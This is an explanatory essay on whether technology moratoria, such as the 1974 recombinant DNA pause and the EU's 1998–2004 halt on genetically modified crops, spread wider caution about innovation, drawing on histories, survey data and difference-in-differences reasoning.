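# Do technology moratoria change a society's wider attitudes toward innovation and risk?

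## What a moratorium is and how caution could spread from it

Governments, research funders and scientists sometimes suspend work on a technology while they decide what to do about its risks. The suspension may also change how people think about that technology, about others like it, or about innovation in general, and regulators may copy the restriction into other fields. Proposals to pause the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have increased interest in these effects. Some critics argue that such a pause would create caution that outlasts it and continues to hold back AI, and perhaps other fields. Most of the evidence on this comes from halts to other technologies, such as genetically modified crops, nuclear power and fracking.

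### Moratoria, bans and phase-outs

The legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as "a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity". The word comes from Roman law, where it meant a delay of payment that the emperor allowed. Whoever sets up a moratorium has to decide what it covers, who adopts it, whom it binds and how it ends. It can end on a set date, after an outside event, by a vote at an annual meeting, or through a combination of these. Afterwards the activity may resume, freely or under controls, or become illegal.

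A permanent ban has no built-in end, and ordinary regulation lets the activity continue under conditions. A phase-out is a decision to end the use of a technology already in use, on a set schedule. Germany went from a moratorium to a phase-out within three months. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the government announced a temporary shutdown of its eight oldest reactors (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014, *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*). On 30 May it announced a law to close those eight permanently and retire the rest by 2022.

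It is not always clear whether a policy is a moratorium. In 1999 twelve European Union governments, enough to block any approval, said they would hold up new authorisations of genetically modified organisms until stricter rules existed. This was a de facto moratorium, because no law imposed it, and the EU's official position is that there never was one. A moratorium is also hard to tell from a ban if nobody can meet the conditions for ending it. Herzog and Parson found that one campaign group used the two words interchangeably in its proposals on climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset global warming.

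One article compares twelve moratoria and sorts them by purpose. It reports finding no earlier study that drew on more than two cases. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to study a poorly understood danger and write controls for it. The article's clearest example of success is the recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s, when biologists held off from certain gene-splicing experiments. A principled-conflict moratorium grows out of a dispute in which one side thinks the activity is wrong whatever its risks. The only pure example among the twelve was a de facto halt to fetal research, where opponents of the research did not appeal to uncertain dangers. A bargaining moratorium stops negotiators from provoking one another while they look for a deal. Seven countries had made claims to parts of Antarctica, some of which overlapped, and a freeze on those claims has supported the continent's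 system of government for decades.

The purpose of a moratorium probably affects what onlookers conclude from it. Officials who call a moratorium to manage risk signal that they suspect a danger, and they can withdraw that warning after the assessment that follows. When a moratorium rests on a moral objection, no assessment can remove the objection. A freeze on territorial claims doesn't imply any danger. Many cases are mixed, however, and the same halt on genetically modified crops could look like a safety check to one European and a judgment on agribusiness to another.

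### Where the caution could appear

Suppose a government halts gene-edited crops. The narrowest effect would be that people become warier of those crops. They might also become warier of similar technologies, such as gene therapy or meat grown from cells. They might come to doubt new technology in general, or become less willing to take any kind of risk. Officials might also apply similar restrictions in unrelated fields, for instance by requiring drone makers to prove their products are safe before selling them.

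Even strong wariness about genetically modified crops would not count as a spread of caution unless it extended beyond them. An effect at one level also doesn't guarantee an effect at the next, since many people who distrust modified food eagerly buy new phones. Polls can detect a change in public attitudes, but regulators can extend a restriction without any change in opinion, and evidence of that is found in statutes, agency guidance and refused applications.

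### What could carry it

The simplest way caution could spread is through inference. Most people know little about a new technology, so when the authorities stop it, people may reasonably suppose that the authorities know of a danger. Compulsory labels on genetically engineered food, a much milder measure, raised the same worry. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, describe a dispute in which one side expected shoppers to read a label as a warning, while the other expected it to give them a sense of control and so make the food seem less risky.

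Caution could spread from one technology to others that resemble it. People tend to judge an unfamiliar risk by a familiar one that seems similar. Westlake, John and Cox, in *Perception spillover from fracking onto public perceptions of novel energy technologies*, use the term "perception spillover" for cases where existing views of one thing shape beliefs about another that those views don't directly concern. The technologies may be physically similar, as when both involve drilling deep underground, or the same institutions may be in charge of them. The British crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease") damaged opinion of genetic modification because people had lost trust in the regulators responsible for both. Spillover can also help a new technology, if people like it for being unlike the one they dislike. If a moratorium spreads caution through resemblance, that caution should be strongest about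 the most similar technologies, weaker about less similar ones, and slight or absent about those with little in common.

Caution can also spread through law and institutions without public opinion changing first. A committee set up for one halt can take on other subjects, and a legal test written for one technology can be applied to another. Herzog and Parson observe that a long moratorium can become a new status quo with its own moral force. When they wrote, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was keeping to a moratorium on weapons tests, although no treaty was in force. But this example only shows persistence within one field. Someone has to choose to carry a rule into a second field, and a record of that choice would be much better evidence of spread than a similarity between two laws.

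Scientists and investors may also become more cautious. A researcher who has watched one field close may avoid the next contested topic, and a funder may decide that it is not worth the trouble. But caution in a field does not show that a moratorium caused it. In climate engineering, Herzog and Parson report that funders, under pressure from both sides, had avoided major commitments, and that general worries about the subject had slowed research. Most of that research was under no binding moratorium.

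### What could work the other way

A halt can also calm people. Herzog and Parson note that this is partly why researchers may back a moratorium on their own work. It signals that they take the danger seriously and gives them time to explain themselves before outsiders impose something harsher. Trust may recover if the assessment looks independent and the controls look strict. In their account, the recombinant DNA pause built enough support for a controlled restart. But after a later pause in virus research, critics grew more concerned because they thought the resulting controls were too lenient, and well-publicised laboratory accidents added to their concern.

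A moratorium can also reduce demand for regulation without changing anyone's fears. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien (2010) compare the public to a thermostat: when policy increases, the wish for more of it falls, other things being equal. Demand depends on the gap between the amount of regulation people want and the amount they have. Someone who wants regulation at 6 on a ten-point scale and sees it at 4 will tell a pollster that there should be more. If a moratorium then moves it to 8, the same person, still wanting 6, will ask for less. A survey that asks only whether there should be "more" or "less" regulation can therefore show a fall in demand when underlying caution has not changed.

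The thermostatic model may not apply to every technology. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* limits it to partisan issues, where people expect different policies from different parties. On nonpartisan issues, opinion does not respond thermostatically to a change of government, and on matters of cultural change it follows its own long trend. A thermostatic backlash is therefore more likely when a technology divides the parties.

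### Why cause is hard to show

If people are more cautious five years after their country halts a technology, the halt may not be the cause, because the fear often came first. Britain suspended fracking, the fracturing of underground rock to release oil and gas, in 2019. A press release on a Cardiff University study, *Controversy around fracking has hit public trust in new climate technologies* (2021), reports that the dispute had affected opinion of newer technologies. The researchers had done their work before the suspension, so the moratorium did not cause the distrust they found. The study, in a passage quoted in Drill or Drop's *Fracking fears hit public trust in climate technologies* (2021), notes that very few empirical papers look for effects of this kind.

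Campaigns also make a moratorium's effect on attitudes harder to isolate, because they continue after the halt begins. Herzog and Parson note that opponents can rally supporters by treating a moratorium as a benchmark of success, so the campaign may cause any shift in opinion during the halt. Lasting differences between societies are another complication. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) reviews eight families of explanation, including national culture, the roles that experts take as advisers, and the finding that people judge risks partly by how much dread they inspire and how unfamiliar they are. In its opening example, pesticide in drinking water, the EU applies a single very low limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre to almost every approved pesticide, while the United States sets a limit for each one based on toxicology,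 costs and benefits. A society that takes the EU's approach might both halt more technologies and worry more about new ones, without either causing the other.

Timing can separate some of these causes. Goebel and colleagues used a yearly German household survey in which about 10,000 people gave interviews in both 2010 and 2011. Roughly half gave their second interview before the Fukushima accident and half after. The share who were "very concerned" about environmental protection rose by 6 to 7 percentage points after the accident and fell by 8 to 9 points after the government announced the nuclear phase-out. The share who rated themselves very averse to risk rose by 1.7 points after the accident, with no sign of a change after the announcement. Worries about crime, health, the economy and job security, checked as a control, did not change. In this case, the accident raised general caution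 a little and the permanent closure did not add to it.

The temporary closure came three days after the Fukushima accident, too soon to separate their effects using the interviews. Goebel and colleagues accept that the closure could have either increased or eased concern, and that fading news coverage probably explains part of the later fall. However, German concern about the environment was still raised three years after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which no comparable shutdown followed. This suggests that the closure may have helped ease concern after Fukushima, but the comparison is imperfect because Chernobyl's fallout reached Germany and Fukushima posed no such threat there.

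### Difference-in-differences

The usual tool for such problems is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopt a policy with the change over the same period in places that don't. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, describe it as arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, a substitute for an experiment when nobody can assign the policy at random. In an invented example, Northland halts a technology, Southland does not, and pollsters in both countries ask whether new technologies in general do more harm than good.

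| Share answering "more harm" | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (moratorium) | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Southland (none) | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 12 points | **+2 points** |

Northland changed by 12 points, but Southland changed by 10 without a moratorium, so the estimated effect of the moratorium is only 2 points. This estimate assumes that, without the moratorium, Northland would have changed by as much as Southland did, though the two countries need not start at the same level. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains that nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody can observe how Northland would have changed without the moratorium. Similar trends in earlier years make the assumption more believable but do not prove it.

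The answer can also depend on whether change is measured in percentage points or in proportion to the starting level. As *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out, trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. Southland's share rose by 10 points, which was half its starting level. If Northland's share had also risen by half, it would have reached 45%, so by this measure the moratorium *lowered* suspicion by 3 points.

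A harder problem is that countries choose whether to adopt a moratorium. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, show that the shared-trend assumption is only as credible as the explanation of why places adopted the policy and how their outcomes would have changed without it. If Northland acted because fear was rising, and fear kept rising, researchers using this method will wrongly attribute the increase to the moratorium. If Northland acted at the peak of a scare that would have faded anyway, they will wrongly attribute the decline to it. An accident that frightened only Northland would bias the comparison in the same way. The best comparison is therefore a place that had the same accident or campaign but no moratorium.

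Kolodinsky and Lusk applied the method to Vermont, which in July 2016 became the only American state to bring compulsory labelling of genetically engineered food into force. They compared attitudes there with those in the rest of the country on five-point scales, where a higher score means more opposition or concern. Vermont's average fell from 3.85 to 3.62 while the national average rose from 3.23 to 3.27, a difference-in-differences of −0.28. Their reported 19% drop in opposition comes from a version of the model that allows each place its own trend, which doubles the estimate.

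That figure is uncertain for two reasons. First, the surveys asked Vermonters whether they supported or opposed such food, but asked everyone else how concerned they were about it as a health hazard. Subtraction removes a fixed gap between answers to the two questions, but it doesn't help if answers to one question change more easily. Second, and more importantly, the result depends on the dates compared. Vermont's score had jumped to 4.01 in March 2016, shortly before the labels appeared, and much of the measured fall was from that peak. Between the first survey, in March 2014, and the last, in March 2017, Vermont's average fell by only 0.03 and the national average did not change. The surveys provide weak evidence that the labels reassured people and no evidence that they frightened them.

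## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and 1975

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and apparently all of them did. Because no country carried on as before, researchers lack the unaffected comparison group that difference-in-differences requires. The evidence on whether this moratorium spread caution comes from the order of events, the laws that passed or failed afterwards, and a few American opinion surveys.

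### The letter, the conference and the guidelines

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined together from different sources, often from different species. Concern about it began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus, SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the course's instructor, Robert Pollack, objected that the altered bacteria might cause disease. Berg could not be certain that the laboratory's staff were safe, and postponed the experiment. In 1973 another of his students, John Morrow, cloned animal DNA in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. That summer, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences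 to investigate the hazards.

The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published an open letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment until they had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules spreading. One type would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The other would link DNA from cancer-causing viruses to other viruses or to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The committee also urged great care with any other recombinant DNA work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, but did not ask anyone to stop it.

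Many scientists doubted that the danger justified the pause, but Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied. Herzog and Parson accept this account, which comes from the organisers, since Singer had helped Berg run the conference that followed. Yi mentions one laboratory that broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene, but those were the later rules that came out of the conference.

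The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Over the objections of a vocal minority, the scientists agreed that the research should resume, with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk. Herzog and Parson recount that the scientists kept two kinds of work off limits, experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and experiments that used more than ten litres of culture. The general pause had lasted seven months.

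The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, issued guidelines based on these recommendations in mid-1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Physical containment ranged from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, EK2, researchers had to use a strain so disabled that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

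The NIH chose not to make the guidelines binding regulations, partly so that it could change them quickly. It began revising them within months, as evidence grew that scientists had overestimated the risks. Berg and Singer write that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught some of them.

### Cambridge and Congress

At first the public became more worried. Newspapers had paid little attention to recombinant DNA before Asilomar, but the conference prompted scare headlines, according to *Doomsday*, a Time report from the period. Two months after the conference, Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings.

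The best-known local moratorium was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of physical containment, and several of its own biologists objected. In June 1976 a local weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. On 7 July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain kinds of experiment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The council later extended it by three months.

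The council also set up a review board of residents, among them clerical workers and physicians. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal guidelines. The next month the whole council, even Vellucci, voted to make nearly all of the board's recommendations law.

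The 1974 letter was only one cause of this dispute. The council acted more than a year after the pause ended, and Harvard's building plans were the immediate trigger. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows that much of the anger was local. Vellucci had fought Harvard for years, once proposing to pave Harvard Yard for parking, and he represented an industrial district whose residents were used to hazardous workplaces near their homes. Science for the People, a left-wing group that grew out of the antiwar movement, supplied much of the scientific criticism. The letter and the conference probably made the group's warnings more believable, since leading biologists had already said publicly that the experiments might be dangerous.

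Ann Arbor, Michigan, had acted before Cambridge, and Berkeley and San Diego also sought to regulate research at their universities. In California, Governor Jerry Brown supported a draft state law much tougher than the federal guidelines, according to *One city's concern* (The Press, 1977). Members of Congress introduced several bills, and most biotechnology firms followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, partly in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. None of the bills passed. By then many scientists were arguing that the early fears had been exaggerated and that a new law would only add bureaucracy.

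All of this caution was about recombinant DNA. The laws and bills extended restrictions from federally funded laboratories to cities and private firms, but not to other technologies.

The regulation of products comes closer to showing that caution spread beyond the laboratory. Berg and Singer concede that the early debate concentrated on the novelty of the technique, and say that the agencies responsible for foods, drugs, chemicals and crops therefore judged its products by special criteria. Plants with precise, known genetic changes faced stricter requirements than conventionally bred plants, which probably carried unknown ones. In their account, a worry about laboratory bacteria thus affected how crops were regulated, and it persisted after evidence showed that the laboratory work was safe. But they cite no agency decision that relied on the pause, and regulators might have treated engineered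 crops as a special case without it. The stricter requirements also did not extend to conventional breeding.

### The industry that followed

The pause did not keep investors away for long. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the pause was still in force, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. McKibben (1980), in *The Gene-Splicers Return*, reported that Biogen was planning a large facility in Cambridge, where many people had feared that the city's rules had driven the new science out.

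Scheffler argues that the local rules helped the industry to settle. Companies needed loans to build laboratories and factories, and lenders wanted assurance that neighbours or officials would not shut the buildings down. Cambridge had already debated recombinant DNA and written its rules, but the same dispute could still break out in towns without them. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had their own regulations on recombinant DNA. Activists and populist mayors had originally demanded such rules, but the demand now came from the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council and property developers, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025). When Cambridge once accidentally left its rules out of the published bylaws, Biogen reminded the city to put them back.

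Rules did put off some companies. In 1981 Genetics Institute withdrew its plan for a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which was considering an ordinance like Cambridge's. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation* reported that the mayor thought the ordinance was the reason. The area's universities would have attracted firms in any case because they supplied scientists. Old fears could also return, as in 1982, when a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink and the company's president had to answer pointed questions from city officials. The growth of the industry therefore rules out a lasting retreat by investors but is weaker evidence of what the public thought.

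### What Americans thought in 1986

The fullest early survey is *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987), from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The polling firm Louis Harris & Associates interviewed 1,273 American adults for it by telephone between 30 October and 17 November 1986. Of these, 66% thought genetic engineering would make life better for everyone, and 82% wanted the research to continue. But 52% thought its products were at least somewhat likely to be a serious danger to people or the environment, and 77% agreed that the potential danger made strict regulation necessary.

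No comparable survey from before the pause is known, so these figures cannot show whether the pause changed public opinion on genetic engineering. They do suggest that few people remembered the pause as a warning, since only 19% said they had heard of any potential dangers from genetically engineered products. Agres reports in *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes* that in another survey, for the pharmaceutical company Novo Laboratories, 39% had not heard of genetic engineering at all.

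Some of the unease long predated the technology. Among people who had heard of using genetic manipulation to create hybrid plants and animals, 24% thought it morally wrong, while 26% of those who knew about ordinary crossbreeding thought that was wrong, even though nobody had halted it. The Office of Technology Assessment linked the objection partly to religious background and partly to a belief that people should not meddle with nature.

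The report does contain a figure for science in general from before the pause. The National Science Foundation asked in 1972 and 1976 whether society's control over science and technology should increase, decrease or stay the same, and Harris asked again in 1986. The last column leaves out people who were not sure.

| Year | Increase | Decrease | Stay the same | Not sure | Increase, among those with an opinion |
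|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 28% | 7% | 48% | 17% | 34% |
| 1976 | 31% | 10% | 45% | 14% | 36% |
| 1986 | 43% | 8% | 46% | 2% | 44% |

Demand for control barely changed between 1972 and 1976, a period that included the letter and Asilomar. The small rise among people with an opinion could be sampling error. Most of the increase came in the following decade, while the NIH was relaxing its guidelines. The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India also happened in that decade, and any of them is a likelier cause than a seven-month pause in laboratory work. The Reagan administration's deregulation may have contributed too, since under the thermostatic model people ask for more regulation when they are getting less. Part of the increase may not be real, because different organisations ran the surveys and far fewer people answered "not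 sure" in the last one.

Other answers show no sign of a general turn against science. In 1986, 62% expected the benefits of continued innovation to outweigh the risks over the next 20 years, up from 58% in 1980. The share who expected the opposite also rose, from 25% to 28%, as fewer people were unsure. Among those who took a side, about 70% were optimistic in both years. The National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, later reported that Americans' confidence in the scientific community had remained high for several decades. A collapse of confidence would be visible in these figures, but a small effect could easily go undetected.

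One finding does show particular caution about unknown risks. A majority (55%) would have approved an organism that greatly increased farm production even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing some local species of plant or fish. Only 46% would have approved it if the risk were "unknown, but very remote". The 1974 letter was based on the same kind of concern, about a danger that nobody could yet estimate. But people may be wary of unknown risks even without a moratorium.

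### Did the pause build trust or raise alarm?

Berg and Singer believe the pause built trust. In their view, scientists' openness about the hazards encouraged a responsible public debate and made officials willing to adopt guidelines that could be loosened as knowledge grew. The United States avoided restrictive national legislation, and scientists benefited in the long run. The National Library of Medicine agrees that the scientists' efforts did much to calm public concern.

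The order of events supports part of this. The guidelines were in place when Congress considered its bills, so legislators who were unsure about a new law had an alternative. But the letter and the conference had helped create the demand for those bills, so the pause deserves only limited credit for preventing a law that might not have been proposed without it. Falling risk estimates may explain the bills' failure just as well. Scientists might have produced those estimates without a pause, though perhaps not before an alarmed Congress had passed a law.

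Time's reporters wrote that the scientists left Asilomar believing they had calmed the public, but had only made it more afraid. One critic joked that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Yet much of the fear was older than the pause. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, traces public arguments about genetic engineering in the United States and West Germany back to the 1960s, when prominent scientists were predicting human cloning and the genetic improvement of humanity. Hermann Muller, a Nobel laureate and lifelong eugenicist, imagined society producing copies of people like Einstein or Lincoln. In Brandt's account, Asilomar narrowed this long argument about human values to questions of laboratory safety, while the wider fears remained.

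West German scientists faced the same worldwide pause as scientists elsewhere, but by the 1980s the West German debate was far more intense than the American, British or French one. The public treated recombinant DNA, cloning, embryo research and in-vitro fertilisation as parts of a single threat. Germans had been connecting these subjects since the 1960s, often with Nazi eugenics in mind, so the pause cannot explain why they made the connection. It also cannot explain why German opinion differed so much from opinion in other countries, because they had the same pause.

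Berg and Singer acknowledge that the organisers deliberately left ethical and legal questions off the agenda, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications still seemed remote. Yi summarises the case of critics who call this technocratic and say it excluded people whom the technology might affect. In *Taking responsibility*, written for the fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) sees the conference's legacy more in the idea that scientists should govern themselves than in any particular rule. The criticism applies less to later decisions, since Scheffler's history shows that residents and city officials took part in them. Even so, the Cambridge review board decided that the "philosophical issues" lay outside its task.

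The narrow agenda probably made it easier to end the pause. Experiments could show that laboratory bacteria were safer than biologists had feared, but they could not settle whether people ought to alter living things. People still disagreed about that after the safety rules had loosened. In 1995, religious leaders from 80 faiths and denominations opposed patents on human genes and genetically engineered animals.

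### Asilomar as a model for later moratoria

Scientists and commentators have since called for "another Asilomar" on synthetic biology and nanotechnology, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The clearest later example is human germline editing, which changes genes in embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. In January 2015 a group of American scientists met in Napa, California, to discuss CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes. Two months later they called for a moratorium on its use in human embryos, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee afterwards backed the call. A commentary published by the Progress Educational Trust says the scientists drew on the Asilomar framework. It criticises both efforts for the same "democratic deficit", because a small group met behind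 closed doors and chose which questions mattered.

If that account is right, this is a deliberate transfer from one field to another. However, the scientists mainly borrowed a procedure, which was to stop, assess the danger, and resume under controls if the danger proved manageable. Many biologists admire Asilomar because the research went ahead. Berg and Singer themselves recommended the approach for other fields, partly because regulators often leave strict rules in place after a risk turns out to be small.

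The fear of germline editing did not come from the pause. Muller had discussed altering human genes in the late 1950s, and critics were attacking such ideas in the 1960s. In 1995 Berg and Singer opposed attempting germline modification without proof that it was beneficial and completely safe, for reasons specific to changing human beings. The American public was more permissive. In the 1986 survey, 42% called changing the genetic makeup of human cells morally wrong, but 84% approved of doing it to stop children inheriting a usually fatal disease. A majority also supported correcting potentially fatal defects in germline cells.

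Asilomar may still have made scientists more willing to propose a halt, because it gave them a respected precedent and a familiar way to end one. That would mean caution had spread modestly within the profession. To show this, a historian would need evidence that the Napa group would not have called for a moratorium without the example of 1974.

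## Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops in 1998 and did not start again until 2004. This halt left much better evidence about public attitudes than the recombinant DNA pause did, because the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's survey series, asked people about biotechnology before, during and after the halt. The halt also allows a test of whether caution spreads from one technology to another through law, because European courts and legislators later had to decide whether gene editing should face the same rules as genetic modification.

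### How approvals stopped and resumed

Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to sell a modified crop applied to one national government. If other governments objected, all member governments voted, and larger countries had more votes. The EU granted its last approvals under this system in October 1998. Crops already approved stayed legal, and Spanish farmers kept growing an insect-resistant maize throughout the moratorium.

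Opposition had grown quickly over the previous two years. Unlabelled modified soya from the United States began arriving in late 1996, after the BSE crisis had damaged trust in food regulators. News of Dolly, the cloned sheep, followed in 1997. In May 1999 a laboratory study reported that pollen from modified maize could kill the caterpillars of monarch butterflies.

The next month Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. The five had 30 of the 87 votes among EU governments, and 26 were enough to prevent a decision. Seven other governments made a softer declaration that they would approve only products shown to be harmless. The Commission could approve a product when governments were deadlocked, but it left the applications waiting.

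The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 until at least August 2003, and that this had caused undue delay. The panel did not rule on whether the genetically modified products were safe.

Meanwhile the EU wrote the rules that the five governments had demanded as a condition for ending the moratorium. A 2001 directive required companies to monitor a crop's effects after approval and limited each approval to ten years. Two regulations that took effect in April 2004 made companies keep records of modified ingredients at every stage of production and distribution, and label any food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was modified. In May 2004 the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn for import, after ministers had again failed to agree.

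Farmers saw little change. The Commission did not approve another crop for cultivation until 2010, when it allowed Amflora, a potato grown for industrial starch. According to the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, Amflora and MON 810 maize were then the only modified crops farmers could legally plant. Six European countries grew about 95,000 hectares of genetically modified crops in 2009, compared with 134 million hectares worldwide.

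Six other countries (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary and Luxembourg) had banned cultivation under a safeguard clause, which lets a government act against an approved product if it has new evidence of a risk. The World Trade Organization's panel had ruled that the bans it examined lacked a proper risk assessment. In 2015 the EU let governments refuse cultivation for other reasons, such as farm policy or land use, and 17 of the 28 members opted out for their whole territory. Restrictions on the crops the moratorium covered have therefore outlasted it by more than two decades.

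### Optimism about biotechnology

Since 1991 Eurobarometer interviewers have read out a list of technologies and asked whether each will improve our way of life over the next 20 years, have no effect or make things worse. The survey's authors turn the answers into an optimism index, which leaves out people who don't know:

Index = 100 × (optimists − pessimists) ÷ (optimists + pessimists + those expecting no effect)

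In Denmark in 2010, 62.8% of respondents expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to have a positive effect, 21.3% a negative effect and 8.8% no effect. Optimists outnumbered pessimists by 41.5 points, and 92.9% of respondents gave an opinion, so the index is 100 × 41.5 ÷ 92.9, or about 45. A score of zero means there are as many optimists as pessimists.

The table below compares the five blocking states with the nine other older members that have scores for every year shown (Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom). Each figure is an unweighted mean of the European Commission's published national scores. The two right-hand columns show the share of people with an opinion who agreed that modified food should be encouraged.

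| Year | Biotechnology index, five blocking states | Biotechnology index, nine others | Support for modified food, five blocking states | Support for modified food, nine others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 44% | 54% |
| 1999 | 7.4 | 26.4 | 31% | 45% |
| 2002 | 29.2 | 36.7 | 30% | 49% |
| 2005 | 48.8 | 48.1 | 25% | 36% |
| 2010 | 41.2 | 39.6 | 20% | 32% |

Between 1999 and 2005, the index of optimism about biotechnology rose by 41.4 points in the blocking states and by 21.7 points in the others. A simple difference-in-differences suggests that leading the moratorium made a country almost 20 points more optimistic. If the moratorium had made people more alarmed about biotechnology, optimism should have risen less in the blocking states.

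This result depends almost entirely on the starting year. In 1996 the two groups had nearly the same score. By 1999 the blocking states had fallen by 26 points and the others by only 7, so the blocking states had much more to regain. From 1996 to 2005, the score rose by 15.0 points in the blocking states and 14.4 in the others. With about 1,000 interviews per country, that 0.6-point difference is within sampling error.

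The pattern was most extreme in Greece, where the index fell from 22 in 1996 to −33 in 1999, then rose to 19 by 2005. The five governments acted at the height of a scare that might have faded anyway. Part of the recovery may also be statistical, since an unusually low result in one sample is usually followed by one closer to the average.

The fall was also well under way before the moratorium. In the blocking states, the index had already dropped from 52.8 in 1991 to 33.8 in 1996. The steepest drop came between the 1996 and 1999 surveys, and the EU was still approving crops for most of that time. The 1999 survey took place late in the year, a few months after the five governments' declaration, so the moratorium could have added to the decline near the end, but it cannot have started it.

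A more basic problem with the comparison is that, as with the recombinant DNA pause, no group was unaffected. No company could get a new approval in Portugal or Ireland either.

*Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) found that nearly every country's index fell until 1999 and then rose, and concluded that the explanation was unlikely to be purely national. It suggested that modified crops shaped people's idea of biotechnology in the 1990s and medical advances shaped it in the 2000s. The moratorium might have contributed to this shift by taking new crops out of the news. Since it applied everywhere at once, the surveys cannot separate its effect from that of medical news.

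By 2010, six years after approvals resumed, the index had fallen again in both groups. Across the EU, the share of optimists had held steady while the share of pessimists had grown from 12% to 20%, matched mostly by a fall in the share expecting no effect. A change in the question may explain some of the fall in the index. Until 2005 half the sample heard "biotechnology" and the other half "genetic engineering", whereas in 2010 everyone heard both terms. In 2005 the share of optimists was 8 points higher among those who heard "biotechnology", and over 20 points higher in Denmark, Germany and Austria.

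Optimism about biotechnology in 2005 was roughly back to its 1991 level, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting fear of the whole field. The evidence does not show, however, that the moratorium improved opinion of biotechnology.

### Support for modified food

Opinion of modified food did not recover in the same way. From 1996 to 2010, average support fell by 24 percentage points in the blocking states and by 22 in the nine others. Support fell from 59% to 30% in the Netherlands and from 49% to 10% in Greece. Between 1999 and 2005, people became more hopeful about biotechnology in general but less willing to encourage modified food.

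The timing does not clearly show that the moratorium reduced support. Support fell between 1996 and 1999, mostly before the moratorium began. Between 1999 and 2002, when the moratorium was fully in force, support barely changed in the blocking states and rose slightly in the others. The next large drop came between 2002 and 2005, as the moratorium ended and the new labelling rules began. The moratorium could have had a delayed effect, but so could years of campaigning, and the return of approvals may have revived the dispute.

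Gaskell and colleagues traced the drop after 2002 to a fall in the number of people who thought modified food was risky but worth the risk, even though the number who saw no risk had risen slightly in many countries by 2005. The researchers argued that opposition would continue unless consumers saw a benefit in the products. The crops then on sale mainly helped farmers, by resisting insects or weedkiller, so shoppers had little reason to accept even a small risk.

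Support was especially low where governments had banned cultivation. In 2010 it averaged 20% in the six countries with bans and 33% in the six that grew modified crops. According to the European Commission report, this suggests "a link between private attitudes and public policies". But support was only 16% in Romania, which grew the crops, and 32% in Hungary, which banned them.

A ban may make people dislike genetically modified crops by acting as a warning and keeping people from getting used to them, or governments may ban what their voters already dislike. Something else, such as a strong organic farming movement, could also cause both the ban and the dislike.

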